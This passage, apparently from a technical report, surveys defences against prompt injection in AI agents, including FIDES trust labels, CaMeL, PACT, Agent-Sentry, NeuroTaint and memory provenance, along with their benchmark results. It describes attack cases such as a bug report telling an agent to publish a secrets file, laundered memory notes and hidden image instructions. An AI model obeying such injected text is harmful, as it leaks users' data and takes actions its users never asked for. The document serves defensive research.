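Summaries cause the most trouble. Software can hash an agent's exact context and store a copy, so an investigator can later establish what the agent read. But a model usually chooses its words partly at random, so rerunning it on the same context can produce a different summary, and a mismatched hash wouldn't show that the original had been altered. Solarin and colleagues could accept small differences between packages because they knew which files don't affect how a program runs. There is no equivalent list of sentences that can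 safely differ between summaries, and one missing "not" can reverse a sentence's meaning.

Even if a provider made the model's output exactly repeatable, a second run would only confirm that the model wrote the summary, since an injected instruction in the context would influence both runs. The software around the model could still attest to the summary's hash, the model's version and the list of inputs. A later agent could then check that nobody had altered the summary and see which outsiders might have influenced it, but it would have to compare the summary with the inputs to find out whether it was accurate.

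## Trust labels enforced by the agent's software: Microsoft's FIDES

In May 2026, Microsoft released FIDES (Flow Integrity Deterministic Enforcement System), which checks the labels on content before every tool call. It is an experimental part of Agent Framework, Microsoft's code library for building agents. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the research design behind FIDES.

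### Combining two labels

The underlying method, information-flow control, tracks a file's contents after somebody has opened it, whereas access control determines who may open it. The computer scientist Dorothy Denning formalized the method mathematically in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), using ordered labels and a rule for combining them.

In FIDES, every piece of content has a trust label i and a confidentiality label c. Untrusted ranks above trusted, and private ranks above public, so a higher label always means more restrictions. When the software combines two pieces of content, the more restrictive label wins on each side:

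(i₁, c₁) ⊔ (i₂, c₂) = (max(i₁, i₂), max(c₁, c₂))

In PromptArmor's sales workflow, the stranger's form response would have been untrusted and public, and the customer records trusted and private. A context with both is untrusted and private, although neither input was. (The released version has a third confidentiality level, above private, for credentials and personal data.)

Costa and colleagues also allow more detailed labels. A trust label can list everyone who may have written a text, and a confidentiality label can list everyone who may read it. When the software combines texts, it takes the union of the writer lists and the intersection of the reader lists. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both.

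Before a tool runs, the software can make two checks on these labels. The first allows a harmful action only if the model chose it in a trusted context. The second allows the agent to send data only if

recipients ⊆ readers(data)

Under the second check, a stranger could still use an injection to influence what the agent sends, but the agent could send it only to people already entitled to read it.

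Microsoft's *Information-flow control* combines the two in a sample policy for Teams messages. The policy permits any message from a trusted context. In an untrusted context, it permits the message if everyone in the channel is allowed to read the content, and otherwise asks the user. A similar policy would have let the email agent in the sales workflow answer strangers freely until customer records entered its context.

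Reader lists also catch leaks that involve no attacker. In one of Microsoft's examples, Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One is from Priya and contains unpublished sales figures, and another is from Marco, who would like to know them. After the agent has read both, the permitted readers of its reply are {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so the agent can't send it to Marco without Alex's approval.

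### A bug report that asks for secrets

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) describes an attack on an agent that sorts bug reports on GitHub. The agent can read issues, read and write files, and post public comments. A stranger opens an issue that looks like an ordinary bug report but also asks the agent to read a file of secrets and publish it in a reply.

| Action | Label or rule | Context afterwards | Outcome |
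| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read the issue | Content is untrusted and public | Untrusted, public | Allowed |
| Read the secrets file | Content is trusted and private | Untrusted, private | Allowed |
| Post a public comment | Tool accepts only public data | Unchanged | Blocked |
| Write a file | Tool refuses an untrusted context | Unchanged | Blocked |

By the second row, the agent is already obeying the stranger. The software allows this because reading a file inside the system doesn't yet harm anyone. But the read raises the context's confidentiality label, so the software blocks the comment. The file write belongs to a variation on the attack, in which the stranger asks the agent to overwrite a settings file. In Microsoft's configuration, the user can override either block.

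Microsoft's explanation of the blocked comment isn't quite consistent. According to one passage in the post, the comment tool refuses to run while any untrusted content is in the context. But the tool's settings contain only the limit on private data, and the step-by-step account gives that limit as the reason for the block. If only that limit applies, a stranger could still get the agent to post a misleading comment, as long as the comment contained no private data.

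The post also describes the check on file writes in two ways. In one, the software refuses the call if the file's path or its new text came from an untrusted source. In the other, it refuses if the model has read anything untrusted during the run. Microsoft's documentation supports the second version, since it ties the refusal to the label of the whole context. According to both pages, one untrusted issue also makes the rest of the run untrusted.

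If a user asks the agent to read an issue and then correct a spelling mistake in an unrelated guide, a check on inputs would allow the edit because neither the path nor the correction comes from the issue. A check on the context refuses it. The refusal is reasonable because the issue may influence every word the model writes after reading it, including the path and the correction. Labels on single arguments can be more precise only if the software knows that a value reached the tool by some other route.

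The checks also don't stop an observer from inferring private information from the agent's choices, a gap that Costa and colleagues acknowledge. They prove that label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which prevents only direct flows of private data to public places. If an agent visits one public page when a private file contains "yes" and another when it contains "no", whoever runs those pages learns the answer without receiving any of the file. Preventing such inferences would mean forbidding almost every publicly visible action after the agent had read anything private, which the researchers consider too restrictive.

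### Hiding text from the model that plans

The bug report example uses a setting that lets the main model read the issue directly. By default, the released version hides untrusted text from the main model. It stores the text and puts a variable, a short name that stands for the text, in the context instead. The main model can pass this name to a tool without reading the text.

If the task requires reading the text, the software gives it to a second model that has no tools. The second model may follow an injected instruction, but it can only produce more text, which the software also labels untrusted and stores.

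Willison proposed this arrangement in 2023 as the dual LLM pattern. Costa and colleagues made two main changes to it in FIDES. FIDES hides only content that would make the context's label more restrictive, so the main model might see an email's trusted timestamp but not its body. It also lets the main model open a variable if it has to, and the context then takes on the variable's label.

For example, a user might ask the agent to summarize their three latest emails and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. The main model fetches the emails, which arrive as variables. It has the second model summarize them, receives the summary as another variable, and passes that variable to the Slack tool. The main model has chosen the tool and the recipient without reading the emails, so the context stays trusted and the message can go out. The emails can still spoil the summary, and Costa and colleagues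 mention one that gets the second model to return an empty summary.

The pattern works less well when the next step depends on the hidden text. If the user asks the agent to check for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar, the main model needs input on whether there is one. FIDES can restrict the second model to answering yes or no, and it records this restriction in the label. A policy can then accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer even if it would reject a full sentence from the same source.

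A yes or no answer carries at most one bit of information, and a choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits. That is too little to convey a new instruction, but the person who wrote the email can still cause a wrong answer, and perhaps a bogus meeting. Ten yes or no answers in one run can together distinguish 1,024 cases, so a careful policy would also limit the number of questions.

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), uses ideas similar to Willison's pattern but has the main model write its plan as code. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues consider its protection comparable to that of FIDES. They say the main difference is that a plan in CaMeL can't depend on what the tools return. CaMeL is therefore poorly suited to a request to complete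 everything on a to-do list, because the model can't plan the tasks before reading the list. An agent using FIDES can read the list, but it then has to work under the restrictions of an untrusted context.

### Security and completed tasks on AgentDojo

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark with 97 user tasks and 36 attacker goals across four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, banking and Slack. The researchers paired each user task with every attacker goal in the same setting and planted instructions in data that the agent would read. They assumed that the attacker knew which tools the agent had.

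The next table gives the results with OpenAI's GPT-4o. The basic agent reads all tool results directly. The attack counts are the researchers' corrected figures, and the percentages are the shares of tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Agent | Successful attacks | Workspace | Travel | Banking | Slack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, no label checks | 152 | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
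| Basic, with label checks | 0 | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, no label checks | 21 | 63.5% | 50.0% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| FIDES, with label checks | 0 | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding text prevented most attacks even without label checks, but 21 succeeded because nothing stopped the main model from opening a variable and continuing as normal. Only adding the label checks reduced the number to zero. The best competing defence the researchers tested, which prompts the model to discard unnecessary tools before it starts, did about as well as hiding text alone, letting 20 attacks through.

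That zero depends on near-perfect labels. AgentDojo doesn't include labels, so the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of the benchmark's attacks used it. This is a reasonable way to test enforcement, but a company setting up a real agent has no list of future attacks on which to base its labels.

It also depends on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successful attacks against FIDES with label checks, but the researchers removed them after inspecting them. Across all the agents, they removed cases in which the software had blocked the action, Slack messages that the policy allowed, and attacks that changed the text of an answer but not what the agent did. A user who relies on the answer might still count that last group as successful attacks.

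Averaged over the four settings, the basic agent without checks completed 84.3% of tasks, and FIDES with checks completed 50.0%. Costa and colleagues call this loss of 34 percentage points "modest", which seems an understatement. FIDES did better than the basic agent with checks, which averaged 41.9%. That lead grew to 16 points with o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering, because o1 was better at using variables. In the travel setting, FIDES completed 68% of tasks with o1, up from 41%. Both models are now old, and more capable ones may lose less.

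A better model can't recover all of the loss, because the policy causes some of it by design. In many banking tasks, the user asks the agent to read a file and do what it describes, such as scheduling a payment. Once the agent opens the file, the context is untrusted and the software blocks the payment. The rule exists to keep a document's text from determining a payment, but in these tasks the user wants it to.

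Other failures came from careless planning or coarse labels. In one Slack task, the agent requested a list of channels even though the user had already named the right channel, and the list made the context untrusted. In a workspace task, the agent couldn't find the right password-reset link because the labels didn't distinguish trusted senders from others. Costa and colleagues point out that a mail server's DMARC check could supply that information.

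One success was partly luck. The user had asked the agent to change their password if it found a suspicious transaction. The untrusted descriptions of the transactions were hidden, so the agent judged by the amounts, decided that a large transaction was suspicious and changed the password. The software allowed the change because the context was still trusted, even though the agent had not seen the descriptions.

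### One untrusted item and the rest of the run

The basic agent's results with label checks show the main practical objection to information-flow control, which researchers call label creep. Labels only become more restrictive, so a long run will usually end up untrusted, even if the one untrusted item had nothing to do with the agent's next action.

Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024), in *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, propose to ignore the labels of documents that the answer didn't need. With only two trust levels, their method works like this:

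1. The model answers the question using all the documents.
2. The software removes the untrusted documents and measures how well the model can still predict that answer.
3. If the prediction is almost as good, the model answers again from the trusted documents alone. The software returns this second answer and labels it trusted.

If x is the question, y the first answer, C the full set of documents and C_T the trusted ones, the condition in step 2 is

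U(y | x, C) − U(y | x, C_T) ≤ λ

where U measures how well the model predicts y, and λ is the loss that the developer will tolerate.

An attacker may be able to manipulate the measurement in step 2, but the label is still correct. The model writes the second answer without access to any untrusted document, so the answer depends only on trusted ones. A mistake in step 2 can make the answer worse, but it can't let a stranger's instruction into it.

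In a test with made-up personal records, the method identified exactly the right documents for 85.9% of questions, choosing from about 16,000 possible combinations each time. It did less well on news articles. When a more permissive label was possible, the method found it in 56.7% of cases with the smaller of two Llama 2 models and in 39.3% with the larger. A third test used only 40 agent conversations, and a more permissive label than the baseline's was possible in just 20 of them. The method found one in more than 85% of those 20.

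The method helps when a search returns the same fact from a trusted and an untrusted source. It doesn't help an agent that has to read a stranger's bug report or a supplier's email, because no trusted document contains the same information. Much of the work people want to give agents involves reading this kind of content.

RTBAS, which Zhong and colleagues introduced in 2025, applies the idea to agents and estimates influence from the model's internal attention or from a second model's judgement. Costa and colleagues say their design could accommodate such methods, but they left them out for simplicity. Microsoft's May 2026 release does not yet use the idea, and the most restrictive label still applies. Microsoft is considering labels that apply to individual messages, or that become less restrictive when the software condenses older parts of the context. An experimental version of GitHub's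 command-line coding agent, Copilot CLI, also keeps one label for the whole context and updates it after every tool result.

Another option is to keep untrusted content away from the agent. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a setting that lets the owner of an automated workflow choose a minimum trust level, and the software withholds everything below it. The run then stays trusted, but an agent that sorts bug reports would never see reports from strangers.

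### Asking the user less often

When the software blocks an action, it can ask the user to approve it instead of ending the task. Kolluri and colleagues argue that this changes how people should judge FIDES. Earlier tests compared it with agents that never needed permission, but many real products ask the user before every action with consequences. Labels let the software skip the request when an action satisfies the policy.

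The researchers therefore counted approval requests on the AgentDojo tasks that each agent completed, as well as the share of tasks it completed without asking at all. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES in which the main model can see the labels and policies and is told to plan around them. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Approval requests | Tasks completed with no request |
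| --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Basic, with label checks | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia cut the number of requests much further, from 36.8 for FIDES to 19.2, but the share of tasks completed with approvals fell slightly, from 75.7% to 73.2%.

Before Prudentia's main model opens a variable, it has to give a reason and list the tool calls it expects to make afterwards. It can also ask the user to endorse the text in the variable, which relabels that text as trusted. If an email contains ten things to do, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving each action. The model can skip the endorsement if it expects to take no further consequential actions.

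Endorsement means users approve fewer things, but each approval carries more risk. A user approving a payment can see the amount and the recipient, whereas endorsing an email lets everything in it influence the rest of the run, including text not visible on the screen. Endorsement is therefore safe only if the software shows the user exactly what the model will read. Kolluri and colleagues decided against a similar shortcut for private data, because whether data should be shared depends too much on the recipient and the occasion.

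They also tested Prudentia on WASP, a benchmark for agents that use a web browser, with simulated versions of GitLab and Reddit. Prudentia blocked every attack and never needed approval, while attackers diverted the basic agent in 14.6% to 61.1% of cases, depending on the model and the site. But the user's tasks were only to post a comment or upvote a post, so the agent never had to open any hidden text. Tasks that depend on untrusted text would better show how Prudentia performs in everyday use.

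The approval counts probably understate how often a real user would be interrupted. They leave out failed tasks, in which agents often attempted one blocked action after another. The researchers also assumed that users would approve harmless requests and stop malicious ones, so they didn't test whether people can tell them apart.

People may not be very good at judging approval prompts. Kolluri and colleagues cite research on confirmation fatigue, in which people see so many security prompts that they stop reading them. Microsoft makes the same argument against asking a person about every consequential action. FIDES reduces the number of prompts, but an agent that sorts public bug reports works in an untrusted context almost all day. If it often has to write files, its owner will approve many harmless edits and may well approve a malicious one too.

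More specific prompts could help. In the May release, the user sees the tool's name and the label that caused the block, which Microsoft describes as coarse. The label "untrusted" doesn't help much if the context contains an issue, two web pages and an email. A prompt that named the source and its author would give the user something to check. The software would take both from its own records, so an attacker couldn't reword them. Developers can also run FIDES without enforcement at first to see how many blocks it would have caused.

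### Sources that nobody labelled

All of this depends on somebody labelling the agent's sources correctly. The software treats output from an unlabelled tool as trusted and public, which Microsoft's May post lists as a limitation. Forgetting to label the office manager's spreadsheet of enquiries would therefore have the same effect as marking it trusted.

Microsoft's documentation gives the opposite default, under which the software treats unlabelled tool output as untrusted, so that a tool someone forgot to label "fails closed rather than open". However, according to the same page, a tool without a label inherits the combined label of its inputs. That makes sense for a tool that translates or summarises what it receives, but not for one that fetches new text. To fetch the spreadsheet, the agent might supply only the spreadsheet's name, which is trusted because it came from the user. The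 strangers' entries would then inherit the trusted label.

Siddiqui and colleagues recommend giving any unlabelled document the most restrictive label. This is safer than trusting it by default, but it makes an agent with many unlabelled tools tedious to use. The documentation shows developers how to switch the default back to trusted, and Microsoft has asked developers whether they would accept the stricter default. Developers can avoid relying on either default by declaring a fetching tool's output untrusted, which takes one line of code.

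Costa and colleagues also assume that attackers can't write the user's messages, so these usually start out trusted. To stop an attack like RovoBlast, the software would have to label text from a link differently from text the user typed.

A default can't correct a wrong label, such as a trusted label on the office manager's mailbox, which also receives mail forwarded from the public address. GitHub's experimental labels have a similar weakness. According to Microsoft, GitHub's MCP server labels files and issues from private repositories as private and trusted. If a company's support form automatically files customers' complaints as issues in a private repository, the agent will receive them with a trusted label, even though anyone could have written them.

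## Tracing origin through summaries, tool arguments and memory

FIDES keeps one label for everything the agent has read, so a single bug report from a stranger restricts the rest of the run. To restrict only the actions that the stranger's text affected, the software has to work out where the details of each action came from. This is fairly easy when the agent copies text but much harder when it rewrites the text or only reacts to it.

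### Copying, rewording and influence

If an agent copies an account number from an email into a payment, ordinary software can find the same digits in both places. In other cases there may be nothing to match:

- A removal firm writes "Payment is due before the crew unloads", and the agent's summary says that the movers want their money in advance.
- A user asks the agent to book whichever of two hotels has better reviews, and a fake review tips the choice. The booking contains the hotel's name, which the user supplied, and nothing from the review.
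- An agent reads a supplier's message and saves a note about where to send invoices. Three weeks later, another run sends an invoice there. The log of that run starts with the note and doesn't include the message.

*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Tang and colleagues, 2026) separates explicit influence, where the outside content is still recognisable in the action, from implicit influence, where it only affects what the agent decides to do. Copying and rewording are both explicit, and the hotel booking is implicit. Either kind can also reach the action later, through memory. In the paper's own, less clear-cut example of implicit influence, a search result makes an agent send its findings to an outside address. That address appears in both the search result and the tool call, so a simple text match could have detected the influence.

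### PACT checks each argument separately

Tool calls are often meant to include outside text. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore proposes PACT (Provenance-Aware Capability Contracts), which checks each argument, or value that the agent passes to a tool.

A contract for the tool gives every argument one of six roles. A target, such as a recipient or a file path, determines where something goes, and content is the text that goes there. The other roles are commands, credentials, selectors that pick out an object, and controls that change how the tool behaves. The contract also sets the lowest trust level that each argument accepts. The levels, from highest to lowest, are trusted constants, the user, tool output and external content. When the agent combines values, the software keeps all their origins and the lowest of their trust levels, much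 as FIDES does.

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page and email the summary to their manager.

| Argument | Role | Lowest level accepted | Intended call | Hijacked call |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recipient | Target | User | Manager's address, from the user: passes | Address from the web page: fails |
| Body | Content | External | Summary of the page: passes | Text from the page: passes |

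One failed check blocks the whole call. Fan and colleagues prove that a rule based only on whether a call contains outside text must get one of these two calls wrong. But FIDES can already handle this request by hiding the page from the model that chooses the recipient. PACT is more useful when that model has to read the page itself.

The researchers first tested PACT with ideal provenance, giving it the correct origin of every value. It judged all 17 cases correctly, nine of them legitimate calls and eight attacks. Simplified versions of FIDES and CaMeL, which the researchers built for the comparison, got 9 and 11 right. PACT's perfect score shows that its rule works when the origins are correct, but getting correct origins is much harder. In a related test, PACT blocked only 80% of attacks when it ignored the origins from earlier steps, because a summary of a web page then looked like ordinary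 tool output.

For a more realistic test on AgentDojo, software drafted contracts for 74 tools from their names and descriptions, and it inferred where each value came from. It looked first for an exact match with something the user had typed or a tool had returned, then for simple transformations. It asked a model about the remaining ambiguous values and fell back on a low trust level when the answer was uncertain. These are the results for the three models that the researchers call the strongest:

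| Model | Tasks completed with no defence | With CaMeL | With PACT | Successful attacks with no defence, out of 27 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-max | 46.4% | 29.9% | 38.1% | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 46.4% | 28.9% | 42.3% | 1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.8% | 30.9% | 46.4% | 3 |

PACT stopped every attack on these models, but all but five of the attacks also failed against the undefended agents. The gain in completed tasks over CaMeL is therefore better evidence for PACT than its perfect security score. For two other Qwen models, the paper gives PACT's security as 96.3% in one place and 100% in another.

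PACT is weakest at inferring the roles of arguments and the origins of values. On 20 real MCP tools, it assigned the right role to 87.1% of arguments and the right origin to 77.4% of values. The errors in origin mostly affected chains that led from a web page to an email, which is PACT's main example. With scattered mistakes in half of the roles, PACT still stopped 88% of attacks, but it stopped only 40% when the researchers labelled every target as content. A consistent mistake of this kind is plausible, because an argument called "query" may be harmless text in a search tool and a command in a database tool.

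The check takes less than 0.3 milliseconds in 99% of cases, not counting any model calls needed to infer an origin. In a seven-day trial with 280 tool calls, PACT blocked all 13 attacks and none of the 267 legitimate calls. Setting up the contracts took 75 minutes. The trial was too small to provide much evidence about false alarms in a busy company.

Fan and colleagues acknowledge that even correct contracts leave two gaps. Harmful text can pass through a permitted argument, so the web page could still put a false claim or a dangerous link into the summary that the manager receives. Outside text can also make the agent choose the wrong tool. For example, text on a page could cause the agent to delete the file that the user wanted summarised, and the filename would pass the check because it came from the user. Similarly, if the user has mentioned two email addresses, a page could influence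 which one gets the message.

PACT also blocks some calls that the user wants, such as paying an invoice to the account printed on it. Its most detailed contracts allow a trusted procedure to certify a value like that account number. The certificate covers only the specified role, and the software still records the invoice as the source.

### Agent-Sentry compares each run with earlier ones

*Agent-Sentry* (Sequeira, Damianakis et al., 2026) describes a system that learns what an agent's legitimate runs look like and blocks actions that don't fit. The system represents each run as a graph in which the points are the user's prompt and the tool calls, and the arrows show which earlier step supplied an argument.

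One of the features it computes is untrusted hop depth, the number of consecutive untrusted retrievals behind a value. A retrieval is a tool call that reads data, and it counts as untrusted if outsiders can write what it reads. In simplified form:

depth(v) = 0, if v came from the user or a trusted tool

depth(v) = 1 + the greatest depth among the retrieval's own arguments, if v came from an untrusted retrieval

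If a value has several sources, the software uses the greatest depth. Suppose a user asks the agent to find a conference venue's booking contact and write to it.

| Step | Depth of the argument it uses | Depth of the value it returns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search the web for the venue's name | 0, from the user | 1 + 0 = 1, a page address |
| Open the page | 1 | 1 + 1 = 2, a link to a brochure |
| Read the brochure | 2 | 1 + 2 = 3, an email address |

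The recipient of the agent's email therefore has a depth of 3. Sequeira and colleagues call a depth of two or more the signature of a laundered injection, but this request is ordinary, and the attack on the sales workflow needed only one untrusted retrieval. Depth is more useful when compared with earlier runs, and one version of Agent-Sentry warns only when depth exceeds the maximum seen in legitimate runs.

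The count also restarts at any tool that the system trusts. Sequeira and colleagues classify an email agent's contacts and drafts as trusted. If the agent saves the address from the brochure as a contact and later reads it back, the depth drops from 3 to 0, even though the address came from a stranger's document.

Agent-Sentry uses the graph to allow an action, block it or mark it as ambiguous. For ambiguous actions, it checks whether values such as account numbers appeared in earlier legitimate runs and come from a trusted source in the current run. The remaining cases go to a model, which decides by comparing the action with the user's request. One version of Agent-Sentry learns from examples with a standard machine-learning method, and another combines hand-written checks into rules.

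| Test | Version | Legitimate runs allowed | Attacks blocked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The researchers' own benchmark, new runs | Learned | 96.4% | 96.8% |
| The researchers' own benchmark, new runs | Rules | 89.3% | 95.3% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, new runs | Learned | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, new runs | Rules | 87.1% | 93.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn, same runs used to build the rules | Rules | 95.1% | 94.3% |

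AgentDyn is a newer benchmark with more open-ended tasks. The paper's abstract reports the figures in the last row. The researchers argue that this is a fair comparison with competing systems, whose policies also draw on knowledge of the whole benchmark. The rows with new runs are a better guide to how Agent-Sentry would handle new tasks. On AgentDojo and AgentDyn, the rules blocked about one legitimate run in eight and the learned version about three in ten.

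Part of the problem was that the two benchmarks supplied only 126 legitimate runs. Their users also often ask the agent to do things like pay the bill in a file, so the correct account number comes from an untrusted source, just as an attacker's would. The model that judges ambiguous cases checks whether a value appears inside instructions to the agent. Sequeira and colleagues admit that it won't reliably catch a realistic fake invoice with the attacker's account number.

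The graph checks take less than 10 milliseconds per run. A call to the judging model takes about 1.2 seconds, and the learned version needs this call for 3.1% of actions, compared with 31% for the rules.

Agent-Sentry also has to assume that earlier runs are a good guide and that the agent reports its sources accurately. The agent is given extra instructions to name the source of each argument, so the graph depends on the same model that an attacker is trying to mislead. The software can catch some false reports by searching earlier untrusted results for the argument's value, but only if the agent copied the value. Sequeira and colleagues claim that an injected action always contains at least one value from an untrusted source. The hotel booking is a counterexample, because the fake review changed the choice without supplying any of the values.

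### NeuroTaint looks for influence after the run

Cai and colleagues built NeuroTaint to find implicit influence as well. It looks through the logs of a finished run for outside sources that influenced a sensitive tool call, but doesn't block anything. It needs complete logs, including the model's written reasoning and every use of memory.

For each sensitive call, NeuroTaint first looks for explicit influence. It searches for a unique marker that it attached to the source, then for shared stretches of text, then for similar meaning, measured with embeddings. Finally, it compares the call with small chunks of the source, because one hostile paragraph has little effect on the embedding of a long page.

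If NeuroTaint finds nothing, it tests for implicit influence. A model receives the agent's history with the outside source replaced by neutral text and predicts whether the agent would still have made the same call. If the model predicts that it would not, NeuroTaint reports that the source influenced the call. The model also gives a confidence score, which Cai and colleagues warn is not a calibrated probability.

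The evaluation of NeuroTaint covered 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks, 200 with outside influence and 200 without. NeuroTaint detected the influence in 187 scenarios and raised 16 false alarms. The table shows most of the scenarios.

| Type of scenario | Number | Flagged by NeuroTaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Copied or nearly copied text | 60 | 60 |
| Text reworded over several steps | 42 | 35 |
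| Influence on a choice | 40 | 37 |
| Influence across sessions or agents | 30 | 28 |
| No influence, but a similar topic | 14 | 14 |
| No influence, and the model already knew the information | 6 | 1 |
| Other scenarios with no influence | 180 | 1 |

NeuroTaint wrongly flagged every case in which the source and the action merely had similar topics. Such cases would come up constantly in an office. For example, an agent might read a removal firm's email and then write a report about the move from the company's own plan.

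False alarms would also make up a larger share of all alarms wherever real influence was rarer than in the benchmark. NeuroTaint flagged 8% of the scenarios without influence. If outside text influenced 100 out of 10,000 sensitive calls, the same error rates would produce about 94 correct alarms and 792 false ones. A second review could help. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the 203 flagged cases, it dismissed all 16 false alarms and kept 179 of the 187 correct ones. However, it was judging whether each action was unsafe, not whether outside text had influenced it.

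Cai and colleagues also report that FIDES found only 54% of the cases with influence. Their version of FIDES flagged nothing on four of the 20 frameworks, which suggests a problem with its setup with those four. FIDES is designed to stop forbidden actions, and this test doesn't show how well it does that because it only measured whether FIDES could identify influence afterwards.

The audit adds about 0.25 seconds per agent step, and each question about implicit influence uses 457 tokens on average. The user doesn't have to wait for the audit because it happens after the run is over. Cai and colleagues do not cover attacks hidden in images.

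### Notes that lose their source

NeuroTaint traces influence through memory by saving each entry's label with it and restoring the label when the agent retrieves the entry in a later session. Ouyang and Hou, who developed a similar system in *MemLineage* (2026), point out that these labels have no cryptographic protection, so anyone who can write to the memory store could change them. They suggest using FIDES to enforce labels during a run and MemLineage to preserve them between runs.

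Many agents have a model condense conversations into short notes instead of storing them whole. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how this can remove the evidence that a note came from an outsider. The note may keep the part that triggers an action but lose the source and any suspicious wording. For example, a supplier's request to use a new billing address might become "Send removal invoices to the new address", which reads like company policy.

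The proposed solution is for the platform to store the source, trust level and change history with each note. A summary must never have more authority than its source. The agent can still use the note to answer a question, but a separate check decides whether the note may determine a risky action. This resembles PACT's distinction between content and targets, applied to text the agent may have read weeks earlier.

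### Binding a label to decoded text

*Agentic AI Defense* (Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues, 2026) proposes "decode-time provenance binding". Decoding here means that a tool converts hidden or encoded content into text, for example by reading the words in an image. (In language models, the term usually means generating tokens.) A text filter can't recognise an instruction in the image before that conversion.

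When such a tool runs, software outside the agent marks the tool's output as untrusted and records the output, the tool, the trust label, the origin and the inputs that the output depended on. It protects the whole record with an HMAC, a keyed hash that nobody can produce without the secret key. If a compromised agent changes the label, the HMAC check fails.

The agent could still present a genuine trusted label from an unrelated item. The software therefore keeps its own record of untrusted text that has entered each agent's context, and blocks sensitive calls from that context whatever label the agent presents. This brings back the main drawback of FIDES, since one decoded image can restrict everything that follows.

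The researchers tested the system with 24 hidden instructions. All 24 caused a leak without a defence, and 15 did so despite text filters. None succeeded against the new system or against a simpler one that labelled decoded text without an HMAC. The HMAC and the ledger made a difference only in further tests with a compromised agent.

The system at first blocked one of three legitimate tasks, a payment that used an invoice number read from an image. It allowed the payment once an authorised step approved the number and logged the approval. Creating and checking the HMAC takes about 17 microseconds, and following a chain of 100 dependencies takes 0.68 milliseconds.

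This works only if developers register every tool that decodes content and route every message between agents through the software. Under the published rule, output from any other tool counts as trusted unless one of its inputs was untrusted. A plain-text instruction in a stranger's email could therefore count as trusted, so a company would also need ordinary trust labels. Yocam and colleagues acknowledge that a hidden instruction can distort a summary even if it can't trigger a sensitive tool.

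### Blocking and auditing

PACT, Agent-Sentry and the system for decoded text check an action before it happens, which matters most for irreversible actions, such as emailing customer records to a stranger. Their checks have to be fast, and each false alarm interrupts somebody's work. NeuroTaint checks afterwards, so it can take longer and use the whole history of the run, but it can't prevent the action.

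An audit can still prevent later harm. If outside text enters an agent's memory on Monday and the agent would first act on it three weeks later, a nightly audit has many chances to find the entry in time. The audit would have to examine what the agent writes to memory, though, and NeuroTaint reports nothing until a sensitive tool call. A company could also use audits to find tools with incorrect contracts or trust labels, and then correct the checks that run before the agent acts.

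### Why inferred influence is weaker evidence

Wang and colleagues distinguish three ways a record can come to link a source to an action. The software that runs the agent may observe and log the link, a person or model may infer it afterwards, or the agent may declare it. They consider the agent's declarations the weakest of the three.

When FIDES passes a hidden email to a tool as a variable, the software moves the text itself and can log exactly what it moved. PACT often infers an origin by matching text, although the same address may appear in both the user's request and a stranger's email. Agent-Sentry starts from the agent's declarations. NeuroTaint identifies implicit influence by inferring what would have happened without the source, which no log can record. The model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show which sources influenced it, because a model can cite a passage it didn't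 use or act on a memory it never mentions.

Rerunning the agent without the source would give better evidence, but the results vary between runs. Suppose the agent books a particular hotel in seven of ten runs with a review and five of ten without it. The review may have influenced the choice, or the difference may be chance. Removing one source at a time can also miss influence. If two emails ask for the same meeting, the agent may still schedule it when either one is removed, so neither appears to have mattered.

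A recorded data flow shows that outside text was available to the model and could have influenced the action, but not that it did. Blocking on this basis is cautious, because the software may restrict too much but won't overlook a source it has recorded.

Inferred influence is better suited to raising an alarm or guiding an investigation than to lifting a restriction, where one wrong inference could let a stranger's text determine a payment. Siddiqui and colleagues avoid this risk by having the model answer again without the untrusted documents.

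## Passing labels and signatures from one system to another

Software like FIDES can track a text's origin only while the text stays inside it. Suppose the office agent at the 12-person company summarises a stranger's enquiry, and its software labels the summary untrusted. The agent then saves the summary in an online task tracker, which receives the text without the label. When a second agent fetches the summary a week later, its software has no record of where the text came from.

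To travel with text, a label needs a separate field that the text's author can't fill in and that the receiving software understands. A precedent for email, *Security Labels in Internet Email* (Zeilenga and Melnikov, 2015), describes one header field for a message's sensitivity label and another that records changes to that label. These labels deal with confidentiality, so they don't cover whether a message may influence an action.

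Many agents reach other services through MCP, so it is an obvious place to carry labels. An MCP server offers tools, and the software around the agent, called the client, calls those tools.

### Hints about tools

Since March 2025, MCP servers have been able to attach hints to their tools. If a server leaves a hint out, the client is supposed to assume the least safe value.

| Hint | What it tells the client | Assumed if missing |
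| --- | --- | --- |
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool only reads | It may change things |
| destructiveHint | Whether its changes can delete or overwrite something | They can |
| idempotentHint | Whether repeating the same call has no further effect | Repeating it may have an effect |
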